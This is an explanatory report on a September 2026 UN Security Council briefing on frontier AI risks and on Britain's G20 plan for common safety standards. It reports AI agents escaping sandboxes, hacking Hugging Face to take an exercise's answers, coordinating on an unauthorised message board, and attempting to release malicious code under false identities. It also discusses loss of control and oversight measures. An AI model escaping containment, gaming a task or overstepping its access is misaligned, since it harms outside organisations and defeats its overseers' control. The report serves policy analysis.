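# How Security Council members responded to the September 2026 AI briefing, and Britain's proposal for international safety standards

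## The briefing of 23 September 2026 and how the Security Council works

On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security, met in New York to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. The first speakers were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and three company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Governments spoke next. Britain announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek common safety standards. The United States rejected new global governance structures, and Russia argued that the subject belongs in other forums.

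These replies dealt with more than whether to regulate AI. A government that wants international standards may prefer voluntary ones, which states or companies promise to follow without a legal duty, or binding ones, which create obligations under international law, as a treaty does. It also has to decide whether the Security Council should have a role. Britain, for example, presented its proposal to the Council while planning to pursue it in the G20.

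### The course of the meeting

France held the Council's monthly presidency in September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. On 14 September, a French diplomatic source had mentioned the plan for the meeting, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). By the eve of the meeting, a French official had given the order of speakers as Bengio, then Altman, then Amodei and Delangue by remote link, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), describes Delangue's connection as glitchy.

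No Chinese company briefed the Council. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, lists the same four invited speakers, none of them from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two Chinese developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Only companies with headquarters in the United States therefore spoke for the industry.

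France had called a ministerial meeting, but of the five permanent members only France and Britain sent ministers. Barrot spoke for France and Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband for Britain. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, represented the United States. China spoke through its permanent representative to the UN, Fu Cong, and Russia through a deputy permanent representative.

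### Why the meeting came in September

Barrot explained the timing a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the French journal Le Grand Continent. During the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted outside the limits set by their developers, although both companies had promised to secure them better. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They took the answers to an exercise they were supposed to solve. In a second series of incidents, versions of Anthropic's Claude that also should have had no internet access entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to suppose that France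 knew of every such case.

UN experts had published an account of the July breach just as the General Assembly opened its annual session. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), they described a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that left their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. Another case emerged while the Council was sitting, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

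Many speakers feared loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The July breach was less severe, since Hugging Face managed to defend itself, but it gave governments a documented case of agents working against their instructions and harming an outside company. Earlier warnings had relied more on laboratory tests and argument.

France also needed a reason to treat AI as a matter of peace and security. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In the Center on International Cooperation's interpretation, this would bring AI within the Council's purview.

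The timing helped, because heads of government and foreign ministers were already in New York for the General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements there; four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Two days before the briefing, a group of states had issued a declaration, "A call for control of frontier AI models". Xi Jinping was also on his way to Washington for a state visit. Borenstein and Peltz report that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had spoken beforehand of a possible "notification mechanism" between the two countries for AI incidents that could affect national security.

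### What the four briefers asked for

The only request that all four briefers made in some form was for incident reporting, which means telling governments or other parties when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest record of their other proposals.

Altman asked for common international standards for frontier AI, including standards for measuring a model's capabilities and assessing its risks. Shared measures would let governments compare their test results. Altman also wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Altman believed companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that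 people can align it (make it pursue the aims they intend), monitor it and keep it safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman said no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable.

Amodei named two dangers, misuse and a loss of control if capabilities grow faster than developers' ability to control them, and proposed cooperation in three areas. The most modest proposal was a set of narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This ban would add little to most governments' obligations, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. The second proposal, verification, would be more demanding. Amodei wanted states to be able to assess the capabilities of frontier models and check whether others were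 keeping their commitments. Third, he proposed common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss-of-control risks, with a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

Bengio was the speaker most critical of the companies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he says that AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human committed them, and that the companies admit to catastrophic risks while offering "no convincing technical solutions". According to Xinhua, he listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he also called for frontier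 AI to be licensed, which would require developers to get permission from a public authority. That authority would then decide whether a company's evidence of safety is strong enough, a question raised by Altman's condition.

Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked. He asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did. That would require a legal duty, which national laws could create as easily as a treaty. Delangue thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between countries, and he recommended wider use of open-source tools. His company's experience supported part of his argument. Reuters reports that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help fight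 off the agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

Delangue also argued that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could alarm the public and should not drive decisions. But Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as ABC News reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

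### Members, votes and texts

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. In September 2026 they were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. The terms of Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia end on 31 December 2026. Half of the elected members that heard the briefing will therefore have left the Council by 2027, the year of Britain's G20 presidency.

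Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a resolution on a substantive matter passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain. Elected members have no veto, but a resolution needs at least four of their votes even if all five permanent members support it. Any resolution on AI would therefore need the United States and Russia each to support it or abstain, whatever the other thirteen members wanted.

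The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on a meeting's agenda, which need nine votes from any members. The country holding the presidency also draws up the month's programme and usually gives one or two meetings to a subject it chooses. France could therefore bring AI before the Council without the agreement of every other permanent member, which makes holding a discussion there far easier than adopting a rule.

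At a Security Council briefing, invited speakers inform the members and the members make statements, but nobody has to agree on anything. If the Council wants to express a common view, it can issue a presidential statement, a text that the president reads out on behalf of all fifteen members. The Council does not vote on the statement, but every member must accept the wording, so even an elected member can hold it up. A presidential statement carries political weight but does not normally create legal duties. The Council votes on resolutions, and some of the decisions in them bind every UN member state.

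The Council can adopt a written text at a briefing. On 11 September 2026, less than two weeks before the AI meeting, it held a counter-terrorism briefing at which members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions reportedly tense talks over references to particular groups and new language on technology. The Council has had its own counter-terrorism bodies since 2001, but a few lines on technology were hard to settle even there. A statement about AI itself would probably have been harder. The Xinhua and Associated Press reports of 23 September describe speeches and mention no adopted text.

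### The Council's earlier meetings on AI

Britain, which now proposes to work through the G20, convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, during its own presidency. According to United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, the debate covered AI's benefits as well as its risks, and Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of a possible "defining moment" for hate speech and disinformation. Anthropic also took part in that meeting. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (Lederer, 2023) quotes its co-founder Jack Clark, who told members that they could not rely on a handful of companies to guarantee safety and urged them to develop ways of testing for capabilities, misuse and flaws. Amodei made much the same request for common testing standards three years later, after agents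 had broken out of a test.

The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records. The United Nations listed it as a signature event of the American Council presidency, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken due to chair. Members also held informal sessions outside the official agenda, including one on AI and hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

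South Korea made an open debate on AI the main event of its Security Council presidency in September 2025. States outside the Council may also ask to speak in an open debate. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises a discussion of AI as a "double-edged sword", in which much of the worry was about misuse and weaponisation, especially in military settings.

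The 2026 briefing was narrower. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control. In debates about weapons or disinformation, the danger comes mainly from people who misuse AI, but members now also had to consider systems that do what neither their developers nor their users want. Most governments depend on AI companies for information about this problem.

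Members had not agreed on whether the Council should deal with AI governance at all. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says this disagreement explains the careful wording of an earlier statement on AI in the Council, backed by four countries. The statement urged states and others to work together on emerging risks but did not claim that the Council should govern AI.

### The Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the G20

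Governments have several other places to pursue international cooperation on AI. Daniel Forti, who oversees UN affairs at the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI but is still in the car.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 as the UN's expert body on the subject. Its forty members assess the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it brings, but they have no power to make rules. Bengio spoke on 23 September as one of the panel's co-chairs.

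Political discussion takes place in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting open to all member states, which the General Assembly set up alongside the panel. Guterres addressed a Dialogue event in New York in September 2025 (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). He called for a global system to govern AI at the Dialogue's Geneva meeting in July 2026 (Youboox, *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation*, 2026). States can exchange views at the Dialogue, but it cannot oblige any of them to act.

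The G20 is not part of the UN. It consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union, and the country that holds its one-year presidency sets the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit. Its declarations are political promises that members adopt by consensus, not treaty obligations. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the G20. None of the Council's ten elected members in September 2026 belongs in its own right, but the European Union's seat covers Denmark, Greece and Latvia, and the African Union's covers the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. Neither seat covers Bahrain, Colombia, Pakistan or Panama.

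## Britain's proposal for common safety standards through the G20

Speaking for Britain on 23 September, Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to make the control of AI central to the group's discussions and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had made a similar promise to the General Assembly the evening before. By the end of November, the plan was called the "Manchester Compact" and had four principles, but Britain had still not published its full G20 priorities or settled whether any of the standards would be binding.

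### Miliband's argument

Miliband began with the testimony members had just heard. He said company heads were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world". Borenstein and Peltz quote him as concluding that the company heads were right, so governments could not ignore them.

Companies rarely gain by telling governments that their own products could cause a disaster, so Altman and Amodei's admission lends some support to the claim that developers need outside supervision. Their testimony is weaker evidence of how strict that supervision should be, because their companies could meet a demanding standard more easily than most smaller competitors.

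If governments cannot leave safety to the companies, they need to know what the companies are building. Burnham had made this point in the General Assembly, where he asked for standards that would give governments transparency and access. A government that knows a model only from its developer's announcements cannot independently judge how dangerous it is. Barrot, for example, doubted that France knew of every incident that summer.

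National laws could secure much of this information, but on 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, gave a reason to act internationally as well. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that no country can be "an isolated island" because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people in Britain can download them regardless of what British law requires of companies in London. An AI agent running on a computer abroad can also attack a British target.

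Britain, which will set the G20's agenda in 2027, has proposed common safety standards through the group. Its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. Kratsios rejected the idea at the same Council meeting, arguing against constraining AI with new global governance structures.

### From Cooper's warning to the General Assembly

British ministers were calling for international rules before the July breach. On 6 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's models began their attack on Hugging Face, Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, warned governments against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*. The comparison suggests how long a delay could last, since the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, twenty-three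 years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Cooper wanted the United States and China to be among the countries that agreed the rules, and she expected AI to dominate foreign policy for the next two years, according to The Guardian's *AI poses ‘Hiroshima’-style threat to humanity without global rules, says Cooper*. She was worried about both how companies develop AI and who obtains it. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026) reports that she called for cooperation before the technology falls into the wrong hands.

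By September Miliband had replaced Cooper as foreign secretary and Burnham was the new prime minister, but Britain still called for international rules on AI. Burnham addressed the General Assembly on 22 September. Much of his speech concerned Russian disinformation and cyber-attacks, a threat he expected AI to multiply (Burnham, *PM speech at UNGA*, 2026). He then announced that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency. Britain would work towards a common set of global principles and standards that provided transparency and access, strengthened countries' preparedness and kept AI development safe, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters and AFP.

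Burnham promised to work towards "principles and standards", a looser phrase than "rules", without saying which practices would fall under each. A principle can be as general as a promise to keep humans in control, while a technical standard has to be exact enough to tell engineers which test to run and what result to record.

Miliband brought the plan to the Security Council the next day and spoke of a single set of global standards. This was a demanding aim because governments would have to agree on tests as well as principles, rather than each applying its own tests at home. Miliband kept AI among his priorities in his first Labour conference speech as foreign secretary on 28 September (LabourList, *Ed Miliband addresses party conference for first time as Foreign Secretary*, 2026).

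### October: the AI Security Institute starts on the details

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that two weeks after the Council meeting, the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. How far the rules should go depends partly on the risks. A government mainly concerned about terrorists using AI to make weapons would want to restrict access to dangerous models, while one concerned about loss of control would also have to look at models that a developer uses only internally.

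In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan gave much of the technical work to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. He said the institute would take a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, while the institute has more than a hundred technical experts.

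That afternoon the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its first view of what developers should improve. The institute argued that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model, so testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late to address them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise described the document as guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

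The document also gave the clearest indication of the institute's approach. The institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and wanted to work with industry on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Best practice describes what competent developers do. A standards body can turn it into a formal text with defined terms and procedures, but companies normally follow such a text by choice unless a law or contract requires it. The institute's October plan concerned the early stages of this process and did not propose a legal duty.

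Some groundwork for common standards already existed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, has ten member institutes, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They completed their first guide to good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China, India, Brazil and Russia, all G20 members, have no institute in the network, so an agreement that included them would have to go beyond the group in which Britain has done most of its technical work.

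Britain also renewed its AI security partnership with Canada on 13 October. The two governments plan to share information about frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Coordinated evaluations would help with the G20 plan because, if two institutes test the same model and get different results, they can find out whether the model behaved differently or the testers used different methods.

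### November: four principles and a warning

In November, Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether Britain's G20 priorities would include the cybersecurity of AI models, the use of AI in cyber-attacks, and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 27 November that Britain wanted cooperation on both the opportunities and the risks of AI, and would give full details of its priorities after the G20 summit in Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not commit Britain to any of the three topics.

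Burnham gave some of those details three days later, on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He brought a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, dated the previous day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. It said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, a possibility known as recursive self-improvement.

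Burnham read out the directors' conclusion that, if development continued on its current course, AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it. The directors qualified that conclusion with another warning about uncertainty. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

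Burnham was more definite than the directors. He told the committee that recursive self-improvement seemed to have come a lot closer in recent months, and in a statement the same day he spoke of a "dangerous tipping point". The letter supports preparing for that possibility, but it does not give a date or establish that AI development without human involvement will happen. The government's case for acting in 2027 therefore depends on the harm that acting late would cause if the warning proves right.

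Burnham put forward four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called guardrails:

- People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
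- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The list had changed since September. Human control moved to the top, and independent checking, which the word "access" had only implied, became a separate principle. Resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, was no longer a separate item, and Burnham dealt with it mainly through domestic measures.

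He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee may help with the disagreements that Breese reported, since it would give departments concerned with security, industry and foreign affairs one place to settle the British position. On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, still listed internal disagreements and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to a deal.

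The timetable is tight partly because the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. But Elmore promised to set out Britain's full priorities only after that summit, so other governments will receive technical proposals before Britain has fully explained the political agreement they are meant to support.

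### What developers would have to show, and to whom

The four principles become easier to assess when one asks who would have to do what.

A developer would give outside experts access to a model for testing. They might ask it to find weaknesses in software, or check whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon, hides its actions or tries to get around restrictions. The AI Security Institute already evaluates models before they are released. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

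Under Burnham's proposal for independent verification, experts would check how well the developer manages its risks as well as testing the model. Burnham suggested to the committee that they could work inside the AI labs, according to a transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). There, they could examine the company's own test results, its monitoring of agents and its protection against theft, and they might notice trouble before a model was ready for release. The attack on Hugging Face began during testing, so an inspection that started only when the company wanted to sell the product would have come too late to prevent it.

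Britain had not explained who would appoint these experts or which companies would have to admit them. It also had not said who would decide whether a developer could continue training a model after an evaluator found that the developer could not control it. Bengio's licensing proposal would give that decision to a public authority. Burnham's four principles include a right to check, but no power to refuse permission.

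Burnham wanted both governments and the public to know about the risks of AI models but did not say what information each should receive. The public could read a general account of a model's dangers, while a government might need confidential details that would help attackers if published. "Rapid" incident reporting also needs a deadline and a definition of an incident. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count, but it is less obvious whether a company should report an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment. Reporting such failures could warn other developers of a common weakness.

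Commercial interests make disclosure harder. Byrne asked Burnham whether the labs would really accept his principles, reminding him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in a report by METR, an outside evaluator. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic argued that the redacted evidence could help other developers move faster. A disclosure rule would have to address this argument, because information a government could use to judge how fast a company is advancing may also help competitors catch up.

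Burnham answered that the principles drew on conversations with leading labs, including Anthropic, and that even people there were becoming worried about acceleration without guardrails. Two days before the hearing, he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Altman. Their concern may make an agreement easier to reach, but it does not commit their companies to giving inspectors information they would rather keep private.

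Resilience would place more of the work on governments and on the organisations that run hospitals, power grids and other essential services. They would need to find weak points, install defences and prepare to keep working during an attack. Countries could help one another by sharing warnings, as Altman had proposed to the Council. Britain had recently suffered an attack on its Department for Work and Pensions. While investigations continued, Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection could account for some of the increase, but the figures help explain why ministers linked AI safety to ordinary cyber defence.

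The control principle is the hardest to turn into a test. A standard can require developers to monitor a model and be able to shut it down. Given the limits that the institute's directors described, passing those checks would not prove that people could control a more capable successor. A standard would therefore have to specify what a developer should do when the evidence is inadequate. Britain's four principles do not include Altman's condition that companies should have strong evidence of safety before they build a system.

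The promise to keep AI away from bad actors is hard to apply to open-weight models. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors, but developers cannot control who uses an open-weight model once they have released it. Britain did not say whether it wanted limits on such releases. Limits could lose it support from open-source advocates such as Delangue, who had recommended wider use of open-source tools to the Council, and from China, which produces some of the most capable open-weight models.

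### Binding force, enforcement and the UN

Burnham called his four principles the start of a conversation, which could lead to anything from a joint declaration to a treaty. The word "compact" doesn't show whether the agreement would be binding. Governments described the 2018 Global Compact for Migration as legally non-binding, while the Compacts of Free Association between the United States and three Pacific states are binding.

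Most of the evidence suggests the standards would be voluntary, at least at first. The AI Security Institute does not want to impose requirements itself, and the Prime Minister's Office spoke of asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation. G20 declarations are political promises and are not legally binding. A later treaty could turn some of the practices into law, but Britain had not announced plans to negotiate one.

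There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary guidance, because testing methods are still changing and governments can revise guidance more quickly than a treaty. A modest first agreement could also bring in states that would reject legal duties. But the companies most willing to follow voluntary guidance may be those that already cooperate with the institute, and a standard meant to prevent a disaster has to reach developers that want to avoid inspection.

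Britain also left enforcement open. Burnham offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which could help them evaluate models but has no authority over companies abroad. Each G20 government could instead supervise the developers in its own territory. The United States and China would then judge most of the leading companies, and other states would need a way to verify those judgments. Burnham's plan would have independent experts check developers, but he did not propose a similar check on governments.

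The UN's role is equally unclear. Britain presented its proposal to the Security Council, but the announcement of 30 November included no role for the Council or for the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. The Scientific Panel could supply evidence for a standard, and the Dialogue could let countries outside the G20 comment on a draft. Britain's position had been closer to the UN in September 2025, when David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, reminded the Council that Britain had first raised AI there two years earlier. The British government published his speech as *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*.

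Britain's plan aims at "global" standards, but most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, even though an attack by an AI agent could harm their hospitals and governments. If the G20 cannot agree, the group could shrink further. Enikos called Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain might go ahead with the countries prepared to join. Such a coalition could agree on stricter tests, but if the United States or China stayed outside, the standards would not cover many of the developers that worry Britain most.

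### Why Britain thinks it can broker a deal

Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Politico. He told the Liaison Committee that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and that its job was to bring others together in the period when governments would have to make the decisive choices. Narayan based Britain's claim to this role on its technical capability and the trust it enjoys.

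The technical part of this claim is the stronger one. Britain founded the institute in November 2023, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, and Burnham credited his predecessor with creating a "global asset". The institute has tested frontier models for three years, longer than most governments have had staff doing such work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. When governments disagree about whether a test is practical, Britain can draw on its own experience instead of relying on a company's answer.

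Britain has also brought the United States and China together before. Both countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration contained general commitments to cooperate but no binding rules, so it is better evidence that Britain can gather governments than that it can get them to agree on detailed standards. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign a declaration that China and France supported. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

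Britain's closeness to the United States could help or hurt the proposal. Burnham announced that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with Washington in the same week that he launched the G20 plan, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*. These ties give Britain a way to discuss sensitive tests with the leading American labs' home government, and the AI Security Institute already works with its American counterpart. However, China has reason to ask whether a military partner of the United States can be neutral about standards that might affect Chinese models.

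Burnham tried to make the plan easier for Washington to accept by using the word "guardrails", which he told MPs was President Trump's phrase. Trump had rejected the push for global AI rules in September, as Stan also reported, though a shared word may help to start a negotiation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China.

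### What Britain requires at home

British law does not require frontier developers to give their models to the AI Security Institute before release, so a company could refuse an evaluation or offer a less capable version of its model. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to the most advanced models is under threat. No general law requires developers to publish what they know about catastrophic risks or to give independent experts access.

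Narayan's comparison with the factory inspectors therefore shows a weakness in the British arrangement. Before 1833 Britain had factory laws but too little capacity to enforce them. The inspectors of 1833 had legal powers, including a right to enter mills. Britain now has a capable institute, but no law lets its experts insist on entry.

British law is closer to the plan in its rules on cyber incidents. Organisations already have to report certain personal data breaches to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, and operators of essential services must separately report serious disruptions. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend its rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and require the organisations covered to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also promised an amendment committing it to review whether its own services should be covered, a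 pressing question after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

These duties fall mainly on the organisation that suffers an attack. They would not place a general duty on AI companies to tell the government when their agents attack someone else or nearly escape from a test. Companies would make such reports under Burnham's transparency principle. The bill would still make Britain better prepared, as would the extra £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

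Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to go further, with binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Narayan repeated in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", but ministers now want an international agreement before they introduce dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Two weeks before Burnham's hearing, Byrne and his colleagues published a report on AI safety that Byrne said set out many of the same principles.

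The government has some reason to wait for the G20 before writing detailed rules. If Britain wrote them now and the G20 chose different tests, developers would face two sets of requirements, and Parliament might have to change the law soon after passing it. Britain also has a smaller market than the United States or the European Union, so a company could delay releasing a product in Britain rather than accept an unwelcome inspection.

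But waiting weakens Britain's position in the negotiation. The European Union, another G20 member, already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Britain will be asking other governments to accept practices it has not made compulsory at home. It would also need time to carry out a binding agreement, because a treaty does not change British domestic law by itself. Parliament would first have to create a legal power to demand the tests and reports that companies now provide voluntarily.

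## France and the ten elected members

Britain left the UN's role in its G20 plan undecided, but France wanted governments to write rules for AI within the UN. In the remarks that reporters recorded, the French foreign minister did not say that those rules should be binding. Two days before the briefing, the leaders of Norway and Finland had launched a declaration on frontier AI, asking for mandatory testing and raising the idea of a new international institution. Three of the Council's ten elected members (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) signed it, but France and Britain did not. Pakistan, another elected member, was more concerned about military AI and about countries that might fall behind.

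### France's case

Barrot chaired the meeting and also spoke for France. According to 尚 and 谭, he said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and supervision, and establish a global mechanism for governing AI.

Governments could meet the first of these demands by improving how developers test and supervise their models, or by slowing new development until testing and supervision catch up. In his reported remarks, Barrot did not choose between the two. The July breach shows why he mentioned control as well as understanding. OpenAI knew enough about its models to try to keep them off the internet, but its barriers failed.

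Rules written within the UN would give every country a say, including the more than 170 UN members that have no seat of their own in the G20, but they could take years to negotiate. The General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a convention against cybercrime in December 2019, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and adopted the text in December 2024. If a treaty on frontier AI took as long, several generations of models would be released before it was adopted, which is hard to reconcile with Barrot's demand that control keep pace with capability.

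Most of the UN's faster methods have less legal force, since General Assembly resolutions are usually recommendations. The Security Council can quickly make binding decisions unless a permanent member vetoes them. Barrot's "global mechanism" could mean any of these arrangements or a new one.

### Whether France wanted binding rules

Barrot does not ask for binding rules in his reported remarks. 尚 and 谭 paraphrase him in Chinese, and their word for rules, 规则, can refer to a voluntary code or a treaty. They mention no legal obligation or penalty.

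Barrot may have wanted something stricter. The two reporters say he asked for stronger 保障监督, which means roughly "guarantees and supervision". It is also the standard Chinese term for the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check, under legal agreements, that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But the wording comes from a translated summary of his speech, so it is weak evidence that France wanted a similar inspectorate for AI.

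France's argument that AI falls within the Council's mandate does not settle the question either, because the briefing France called did not require members to decide anything.

France's next initiative came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron's office released the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a joint text whose signatories affirmed a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, which promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The companies' signatures suggest that the text is a political pledge, since companies do not normally become parties to treaties between states. The Dutch foreign ministry published the text the next day and classed it as a diplomatic statement.

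A shutdown mechanism would let a developer stop a model that behaves dangerously, which is part of what Barrot meant by control. Mistral could not use one to stop the copies of its open-weight models that other people run. Stanciuc also reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement. The complaint is fair if companies can sign the text and then judge for themselves whether they have kept to it.

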